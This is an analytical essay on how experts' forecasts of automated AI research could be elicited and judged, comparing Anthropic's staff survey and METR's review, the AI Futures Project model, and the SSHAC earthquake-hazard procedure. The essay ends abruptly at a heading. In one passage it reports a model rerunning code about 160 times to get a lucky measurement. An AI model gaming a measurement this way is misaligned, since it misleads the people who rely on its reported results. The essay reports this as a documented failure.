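# Structured Elicitation Procedures for Forecasting Automated AI Research and Development

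## What automated AI research is, and how a forecast of it can be judged

Structured elicitation is the practice of obtaining probabilities from experts by a fixed, documented procedure. Governments and companies use it when they must make a decision before conclusive data exist. For example, US nuclear regulators rely on a procedure that the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published in 1997 to estimate how strongly the ground may shake under a reactor. Conclusive data are also missing on when AI systems will do most or all of the work of improving AI, and on how much faster AI would then progress. Experts disagree widely about both. Nobody seems to have applied the SSHAC procedure to AI, so the case for doing so rests on analogy and on evidence about the procedure's parts. The main alternatives are the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several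 rounds, and forecasting tournaments, which score many people's forecasts against what happens. Whether any of these methods would give a better estimate depends on what the experts estimate and on what "better" means.

### The work, and four lines to cross

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in July 2025 with AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. The paper divides AI research into two jobs, which overlap a good deal in practice. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, watch experiments for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets.

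Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation. Forecasters need a stricter definition, with a threshold that has either been met or not. A company's staff survey, a small team's published model, a workshop and a forecasting panel have each used a different kind of threshold.

| Threshold | What would have to be true | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level replacement | AI can do the job of an entry-level researcher | Whether senior work, or the pace of progress, changes |
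| Preferred to programmers | A company forced to choose would keep its AI and give up its human programmers | Who has the ideas and interprets the results |
| Threefold growth in effective compute | AI progress runs at three times its earlier pace | Whether AI caused the speed-up |
| Tenfold algorithmic research | Research on better algorithms runs ten times as fast | Whether computing power keeps up |

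Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. For a survey, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defined its growth by comparing an earlier, weaker model with a later, stronger one. The growth is the factor by which developers would have had to increase the earlier model's computing power to match the later model using the earlier date's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the later model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute grew fourfold. METR then asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, so that a year's progress at the earlier pace would take four months or less.

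Effective compute grows multiplicatively, so a speed-up acts on the exponent. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* in a normal year, a threefold speed-up raises that factor to *g*³, so tenfold annual growth becomes thousandfold. The same arithmetic relates this threshold to the algorithmic one. If computing power and algorithms each supply half of normal growth, measured in logarithms, and computing power keeps its old pace, then algorithms improving *x* times as fast make overall progress (1 + *x*)/2 times as fast. A tenfold algorithmic speed-up therefore makes overall progress 5.5 times as fast, well above the threefold threshold, which requires only *x* = 5 under these assumptions.

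The two thresholds about jobs do not convert as neatly. A company could hand all its programming to AI and speed up very little if programming was not what held it back. METR's question does not specify AI as a cause, so a large enough surge in spending on chips would satisfy it. The measurement also depends on judgment, because no single benchmark can compare models of very different ability. METR therefore had its forecasters imagine a panel of experts rating the models' relative economic value. Probabilities for the four thresholds are not interchangeable, and some of the apparent disagreement between published forecasts arises only because they use different thresholds.

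### Where automation stood in late 2026

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system falls short of replacing an entry-level researcher. By then, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. However, very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and over half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

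In November the company published new measurements in a second *Research acceleration* report (2026). It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of tasks involving complex code for serving models to users.

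The success rate doubled in just seven months, but it covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and those choices change over time. The rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learn what agents do well and delegate more of it, and it can fall if researchers delegate harder tasks. The 46% figure therefore doesn't show what share of AI research AI now does.

The other measurement from that month is of results. It uses pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and METR's researchers analyzed them two days later. Their analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), describes the losses of 13 models on a fixed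 sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

The data are good evidence that pretraining improved very quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about how much of the improvement was due to AI. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered a more ordinary default explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, when it solved the problem, could apply two years of human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. Loss is also only a partial measure of progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*,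 notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the sample of held-out text was small, though he doubts that the bend in the curve is an artifact.

METR investigated the cause by examining one company, Anthropic, from the inside. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The pseudonymous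 writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), suspects a different cause. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the company introduced training for step-by-step reasoning. Coding agents were still too weak then to help much. Anthropic's speed-up may have come from the same change in training, about a year later.

### What the experts disagree about

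Part of the dispute is whether labor or computing power limits research. Researchers have to think of ideas and turn them into code, and then they need chips to test them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which the two matter equally, so that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of computing power for experiments. If computing power is fixed, labor must rise by the square of the desired speed-up. She estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, which takes four to nine times the labor. She raises this to perhaps ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The result depends heavily on the assumed exponents. If labor's exponent were a quarter instead of a half, making algorithms improve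 three times as fast would take 81 times the labor instead of nine.

Toner and colleagues describe a related view based on Amdahl's law from computer science. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and people do the rest at their old pace, research speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI does four fifths of the work ten times as fast, the factor is about 3.6, and it stays below 5 however fast the AI becomes at that share of the work.

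A second disagreement is over how far success at bounded tasks carries over to open-ended research. Much real work is what some of the workshop's participants called "messy": the goal is vague, the context large, and success hard to measure. Tests of AI underrepresent such work because clean tasks are easier to grade. Toner and colleagues order the skills of AI research from engineering at the bottom, through experiments and ideas, to strategy at the top, and in January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two levels. Benchmark results can be misleading even for engineering. One of METR's *Notes*, from March 2026, found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. People may also keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, in which case research could move very fast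 with humans still central to it.

The gains from automated AI research could compound, with each AI researcher producing a better one. Or each round of improvement could take more research effort than the previous round added, and progress would level off even with the research almost fully automated. How companies measure algorithmic gains matters here. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers methods that help much more in large training runs than in small ones (his invented example is a gain of 4 times against 1.1 times). Part of the apparent progress from such methods comes from larger computers, which software alone cannot supply. He concludes that this weakens the case for runaway progress, but only slightly if companies measure their gains every few months, as he guesses they do.

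Toner and colleagues doubt that time will settle this disagreement, since both camps hold assumptions that let them fit contrary evidence into their views. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a skeptic sees a limit to its general intelligence, while an optimist sees poor software tools that someone will soon fix. When AI takes over more tasks, the optimist sees momentum and the skeptic sees the easy tasks running out. Anyone who wants a probability before the event must therefore get it from people who will keep interpreting the same data differently.

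### Scoring a probability

A 20% probability that AI research will speed up threefold before 2029 expresses a degree of belief. The forecaster would consider 20 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the speedup happens. The probability cannot mean that the speedup happens in one out of five repetitions, because there will be no repetitions. The forecaster's uncertainty is largely epistemic, meaning that it would shrink if people knew more, whereas the uncertainty in a throw of dice remains however well one knows the dice.

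Degrees of belief can still be checked against what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on. Single forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not.

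Forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and reports 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 50% would give 0.25 whatever happened, and reporting zero would give an expected score of 0.20.

Suppose one forecaster says 20%, another says 60%, and the event happens. The second scores 0.16 and the first 0.64. Yet the first may be perfectly calibrated, since one in five of the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 20% should happen, and this may be one of them. The outcome is some evidence for the second forecast, favoring it by three to one (0.6 against 0.2). If the event had not happened, the evidence would have favored the first by two to one. Judging calibration takes a long series of forecasts. Even over 25 independent forecasts of 20%, a calibrated forecaster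 should expect five events, give or take two, and would be hard to distinguish from one whose 20% events happen 30% of the time.

Automated AI research will happen once or not at all, and AI forecasters have few other resolved forecasts on which to be judged. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted under human direction, lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. One can score the same forecasters on nearer-term questions, such as next year's benchmark results, but these are easier, and skill at them may not transfer to forecasting automated AI research.

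A claim that a procedure gives "better" estimates may mean that the estimates are more accurate, or closer to what happens, as measured by a lower Brier score. It may instead mean that they are better calibrated. Calibration alone is a weak standard, because someone who answers 30% to every question in a set where 30% of the events occur is perfectly calibrated but shows no ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Testing either claim requires the outcomes of many questions.

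An estimate can also account for uncertainty more completely. A forecaster who trusts only the square-root model of labor and computing power will give too narrow a range if the bottleneck view is also defensible, and a reviewer can notice the omission years before 2029. Finally, an estimate can be more traceable, so that a reader can follow the number back to the evidence and see which assumption affects it most. A fully documented estimate may still be less accurate than a good forecaster's hunch, but a critic will know which step to dispute.

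## How the estimates are made now: a staff survey and a small team's model

Companies and forecasters already estimate how close automated AI research is, without using the SSHAC procedure, the Delphi method or a tournament. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic judged the danger from its best model largely by asking 16 of its employees. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, runs a mathematical model and publishes new forecast dates every few months.

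### Anthropic asks its staff

Anthropic's safety policy at the time included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to set out the main risks from the model having misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic could point to automated tests that earlier models failed, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test described in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, the task was to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of long tasks.

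Anthropic therefore surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. It asked whether better scaffolding and tools had a more than 50% chance of turning Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of the company's models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so Anthropic included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance.

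Eleven respondents thought replacement unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it already possible. Several of the last five had given other answers that fit badly with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or was more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16. Respondents' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

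Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold. It called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and, because of the uncertainty, wrote the risk assessment that the higher threshold would have required.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, is more confident in tone. Its section on automated research gives the final count without the original split and rates the risk of a catastrophe as "very low". Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 is not close to automating AI research because it cannot replace an entry-level researcher. The company treats AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understands AI research best, and it argues that a model that cannot fully automate research poses little risk of this kind. It adds, with low confidence, that its models' progress was fairly steady over the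 previous year.

### METR's objections

The main outside scrutiny came in May 2026 from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to show it. It rated each of its objections as minor or significant. A "significant" problem created real uncertainty about a claim but did not overturn the conclusion.

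The answer scale was a significant problem because its lowest option was "unlikely within 3 months", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Fifteen people who each believed the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as fifteen who believed it was 1%. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting respondents enter any percentage. Percentages would also have allowed the forecasts to be scored, since a Brier score can't be calculated from "below 50%". The three months ended at about the time METR published, so the forecasts could soon have been checked, which is rare for forecasts about automated research.

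In the original version of its review, METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. One of the five people Anthropic contacted never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". After follow-up, the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer.

METR considered the follow-up a minor problem. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it read. Anthropic also contacted only the five people who had given positive answers, so the check could only lower the count. If those five could misread the question in one direction, some of the other eleven may have misread it in the other.

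The survey's framing was another minor problem. The title referred to "ASL 4", the set of safeguards at stake, and respondents read in the opening line that Anthropic would use the survey for "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

METR also rated the sample size a minor issue, which seems right. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees gives a positive answer, up to about 17% of all staff might still hold the positive view, at the 95% confidence level. But surveying the whole company would establish what share of staff held that view, not whether they were right, and METR had significant doubts about that. Its randomized trials of AI coding tools had made it skeptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work, let alone what a model they have just started using might do with better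 tools.

The two remaining objections, both of which METR rated as significant, concern what Anthropic inferred from the survey. The first is that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it, for example if it wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analyzed the results while people chose the direction. Showing that AI can't replace an entry-level researcher doesn't rule this out. The second is that Anthropic hadn't argued for its assumption that AI research would be automated before fields such as dangerous biology.

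METR accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated any risky field. With only the original report, it would probably have disagreed. It expected Anthropic to make two corrections, acknowledging the missing answer and adding that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements in scaffolding. Neither correction would affect the answer scale or the inference from full automation to overall risk.

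### The same judgment on later models

Anthropic had to make the judgment again before METR had finished. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on April 7, under a new version of the policy. The threshold was now either replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or using automation to accelerate AI progress dramatically, for instance doubling it. The new survey had 18 respondents. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to with three months of work on scaffolding. This time Anthropic didn't question them further, though it suspected that follow-up questions would have lowered the numbers.

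The main basis for the decision shifted from the survey to a qualitative judgment by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, who had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgment was hard to explain to others, and it was less confident in the result than it had been for any earlier model. To convey the intuition behind the judgment, it published examples of failures, including one in which the model reran the same code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement.

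By then the data also showed a warning sign, as Anthropic's capability score, which combines many benchmarks, had recently grown between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the bend in the trend is placed. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains to human research, but said that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. It also cited productivity, since staff reported a roughly fourfold average speed-up in their own work and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times that, or around 40-fold. Cotra, however, estimates that perhaps ten times the labor would be enough. Speed-up and labor are not the same quantity, since people can be much faster at their own tasks without the company gaining as much useful labor. Still, if uplift keeps growing exponentially, it will reach tenfold two doublings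 before it reaches 40-fold.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report covered events only up to July 15. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in Anthropic's governance, had the authority to request an external review of the report but had not done so.

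According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in November, in the filing for its share offering, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Under the July version of the policy, meeting the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, given the assessment METR published that week.

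Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with a team the size of two to three full-time employees, and drew on internal data and about fifteen interviews. They estimated that capability scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Even with this much access, METR had to rely on judgment for AI's share of the acceleration, and its guess was perhaps 80%. METR said that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

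### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of runaway AI progress. In December 2025 the group released a model that simulates AI progress in three stages. First, AI takes over coding. This stage ends at a milestone called the Automated Coder, when a leading company would rather give up its programmers than its AI. Next, AI acquires research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Finally, better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, and the model calculates how far this feedback goes.

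All three stages depend on effective compute, so the model needs an estimate of how much an Automated Coder requires. At first the authors inferred this from METR's time horizons, which measure an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, in human working time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the weaknesses of this approach. Nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without programmers, or whether any finite one would, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will bend upward. The authors therefore added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Each author decides how much weight to give each measure.

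A simplified version of the uplift method estimates the time remaining as *D* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1)), where *U* is today's uplift, *D* is the time in which *U* − 1 doubles, and *A* is the uplift of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median values were 2 for *U*, five months for *D* and 20 for *A*, which give 21 months. The table applies the formula from mid-August 2026, changing one of Kokotajlo's values at a time to another number that the authors mention.

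| Input changed | Value | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kokotajlo's medians) | – | May 2028 |
| Today's uplift, from Anthropic's April staff survey | 4 | September 2027 |
| Today's uplift, from the low end of a METR study | 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time, from Anthropic's surveys after a correction | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Endpoint, from the full model | 32 | September 2028 |

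The endpoint is pure judgment and matters less than today's uplift. People have tried to measure today's uplift, but their results differ widely. METR thinks its figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once, which complicates any measure based on how long a task takes.

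The staff surveys have the calibration problem that METR raised in its review, and Anthropic has not always surveyed the same kind of people. In *wunan's shortform*, a forum thread, wunan noted that heavy users of Opus 4.5 reported a median twofold uplift, and suspected that such numbers were inflated. A broader group reported the same median for Opus 4.6, a later and better model. Because the respondents changed along with the model, a trend across these surveys partly reflects who answered them.

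Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time combines measurement and judgment. Anthropic's surveys implied that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means *U* − 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

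There is less to measure for research taste. The team's values for how quickly AI's taste improves ranged from 2.3 for Lifland to 3 for Kokotajlo, and Lifland had just raised his from 2.1 after seeing a forthcoming evaluation by another group. The team also adjusts the model's output by hand. Halstead thought it was too confident and lowered the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

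### How the dates moved

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Little changed | Little changed |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The milestone in the last row is harder to reach because it requires AI researchers that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

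AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April shift mainly to faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of their doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

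In August, Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he had chosen the inputs for all three. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views. They had tried not to look at results while choosing values, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his own uplift values.

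The November revision appeared five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the assessment that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure follows if overall progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, which were the group's most aggressive, the model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. They concluded that the model was wrong but could not establish why.

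They then made new forecasts in several ways. Simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also reran the old model and kept only the simulated histories in which AI's contribution reached 1.7 by November, which gave a median of February 2027. With Kokotajlo's settings, that meant discarding more than 96% of the histories, so the date came from the tail of a model that had just failed. The median moved later when they also required a contribution of 1.2 in May. After weighing all this, they all thought the milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

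They named METR's report as the biggest influence on their views, which makes the forecast sensitive to a number that outsiders cannot check. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were only 1.3. At that level, the same arithmetic puts AI's contribution at 1.24, which would hardly have justified an emergency update. The extrapolations are also weaker if nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's speed-up came from a change in training methods, since a one-time gain need not continue.

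### Criticism, and the authors' own scoring

The authors have responded to criticism partly by changing the model. They added coding uplift partly because of the dispute over whether time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, and they expect uplift to follow a path closer to exponential. They agree that staff may overstate their own uplift, and Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 was half what Anthropic's staff reported. Some readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a forecast of the median date, so in November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later.

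Publishing the parameters has also made disagreement more precise. In a forum discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one commenter compared his date for each milestone with the authors' date, and another asked him for his median value of every adjustable parameter. METR reported that one of its researchers had built a simplified version of the model to forecast nearly full automation of AI research.

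Unusually, the group also checks its past predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August to a range of 70% to 90%. AI's contribution to research was then among the measures furthest behind the scenario, partly because they had lowered their estimate of where it started. In November, using METR's figures, they put it five months ahead of the scenario. The actual contribution can't have changed that much in three months, so most of the swing must come from how poorly anyone can measure it.

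### Who proposed, who judged and who reviewed

| | Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.6 | AI Futures Project's model |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed | An internal team that evaluated the model and wrote up the case | The authors, who built the model and chose its inputs |
| Who judged | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | Each author separately |
| Who reviewed, and when | Another internal team before the decision; METR from March to May 2026, after release | Readers and other forecasters, after each update |
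| Record left | The question, the first answers and the final count, but no individual reasons | Inputs by author and date, reasons for changes, and graded predictions |

The AI Futures Project leaves a much better record of its reasoning than Anthropic's staff survey does. A reader who disagrees with Kokotajlo can change the doubling time and see how the date changes, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can find out why eleven employees thought replacement unlikely. However, nobody in the group has the job of weighing the authors' views against those of people who reject the model. The authors publish separate forecasts, and their 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 does not give a government a single probability distribution to use.

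Anthropic separated the people who made the case from those who criticized it and those who decided, but all of them worked for Anthropic, whose product was at stake. The outside review came too late to affect the survey. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of METR's review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. The earthquake procedure involves independent reviewers from the planning stage onward. If METR had seen the questionnaire before Anthropic's staff did, adding an answer option below 1% would have taken almost no effort.

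## The earthquake hazard procedure: panel roles, workshops and review

The SSHAC procedure grew out of two studies in the 1980s that gave different earthquake hazards for the same nuclear power plants. Seismic hazard estimates are estimates of how many times per year the ground at a site will shake harder than a given level. The shaking that matters most for a reactor is so rare that instruments may never have recorded it nearby. In the central and eastern United States, large earthquakes are uncommon and scientists don't fully understand what causes them, so much of the estimate depends on expert judgment.

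### Two answers for the same reactors

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory carried out one study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry, carried out the other. The studies had 56 sites in common. NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) describes how the two organizations used their experts differently.

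Livermore had one panel for the sources of earthquakes and another for ground motion, meaning how strongly a given earthquake shakes the ground at a given distance. It sent the experts questionnaires and supplied whatever data each one requested. It held no workshops and did not attach names to the experts' answers. EPRI gave all its experts the same database, grouped them into teams that each had a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, and held workshops on the data and the competing hypotheses. It left ground motion to its own project team.

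The median estimates were close, with Livermore's higher by a factor of 1.2 according to DOE (1992), a standard for the US Department of Energy's own nuclear sites. The means differed much more, and Livermore's were consistently higher for shaking with an annual frequency between one in 10,000 and one in a million, the range that usually contributes most to a plant's earthquake risk.

A single extreme answer can produce this pattern. Suppose four experts put the annual frequency of some level of shaking at one in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at one in 1,000. The median is one in 100,000, but the mean is about one in 4,800. One of the five members of Livermore's ground-motion panel gave estimates far outside the range of the other four.

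NRC also traces an important part of the gap to two numbers that describe how often earthquakes occur. Seismologists usually write the yearly number of earthquakes above magnitude *M* as 10^(*a* − *bM*). With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more happens once a century and one of magnitude 7 or more once in 10,000 years. The historical record may establish the magnitude 5 rate fairly well. If *a* is 3.5, *b* must be 1.1 to give that same rate. But the inputs from Livermore's experts did not link *a* to *b*. A calculation that treats them as independent will also combine *a* = 3.5 with *b* = 0.9, which gives ten times as many magnitude 5 earthquakes and 16 times as many of magnitude 7. An expert who saw those rates would probably have objected to them.

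Livermore later questioned its experts again to get better estimates of their uncertainty, and *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1994) reported the new results. Follow-up work did not remove the differences between Livermore's and EPRI's estimates.

### What the committee concluded

NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in 1993. Some sponsors wanted it to settle which study was right, but the committee decided that recommending a better method would be more useful, and published one in 1997. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) write in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that the committee's most important conclusion was that hazard studies differ for procedural rather than technical reasons. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998)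 are slightly more cautious in a later summary, *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, where they call process the "common" cause.

This diagnosis was a judgment. The two studies differed in many ways at once, and the committee chose not to do a forensic comparison that might have separated the causes. Its own executive summary lists differences in the inputs alongside differences in procedure, and it acknowledged that nobody had explained the whole gap. The diagnosis is still plausible, because the faults that Budnitz and colleagues found in earlier studies could easily change a result:

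- Nobody was clearly responsible for the combined estimate.
- Experts had too little face-to-face discussion.
- The same people acted as advocates and judges, sometimes simultaneously.
- Sponsors fixed the formula for combining answers in advance.
- Experts got too little feedback on what their answers implied.

### Five features and a division of labor

The current guidance is NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), which draws on about 20 years of experience. A study must have five features to count as a SSHAC study:

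1. Every participant has a defined role, with stated responsibilities.
2. Experts objectively evaluate all the data, models and methods that could be relevant, including the gaps in them.
3. The experts integrate what they have learned into a distribution that covers the center, body and range of technically defensible interpretations (the best estimate, the shape of the distribution around it, and its limits).
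4. The documentation is detailed enough for an outsider to reproduce the analysis.
5. An independent panel reviews the study while it is under way and writes a closure letter at the end.

The roles keep people who advocate a model apart from people who decide how much weight it gets.

| Role | What the person does | What the person may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Pays for the study, specifies its products and appoints the project manager | Intervene in the work once it has begun, beyond changes to products or schedule |
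| Resource expert | Presents a dataset or method, with all its limitations | Argue for a particular interpretation |
| Proponent | Argues for a model and defends it under questioning | Help decide its weight |
| Evaluator and integrator | Weighs all the models, then builds the final distribution and takes responsibility for it | Favor a model because it is their own |
| Peer reviewer | Challenges the evaluators' reasons and checks that they follow the procedure | Take over the technical judgments |

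Evaluation and integration are separate tasks, but the same people do both. They often have their own models, as the best-informed experts in a small field usually do. An evaluator may briefly act as a proponent if everyone present knows, but must then return to being impartial. During a seismic study for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, the organizers handed out hats labeled "evaluator" and "proponent". If an evaluator keeps favoring one side, the team's leader must remove them. NRC reports that some experts who switched roles pointed out weaknesses in their own models, and a few proposed that the team not use those models.

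Evaluators are responsible for defending the result afterward, which NRC calls intellectual ownership. They must be able and willing to explain the technical basis of every choice and weight, a duty that survey respondents don't have. NRC also advises against calling the procedure "expert elicitation", because in classic elicitation the interviewer assumes that experts already know enough to answer and only need to have their answers drawn out. SSHAC evaluators, by contrast, are supposed to learn during the study and change their minds.

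### Three workshops

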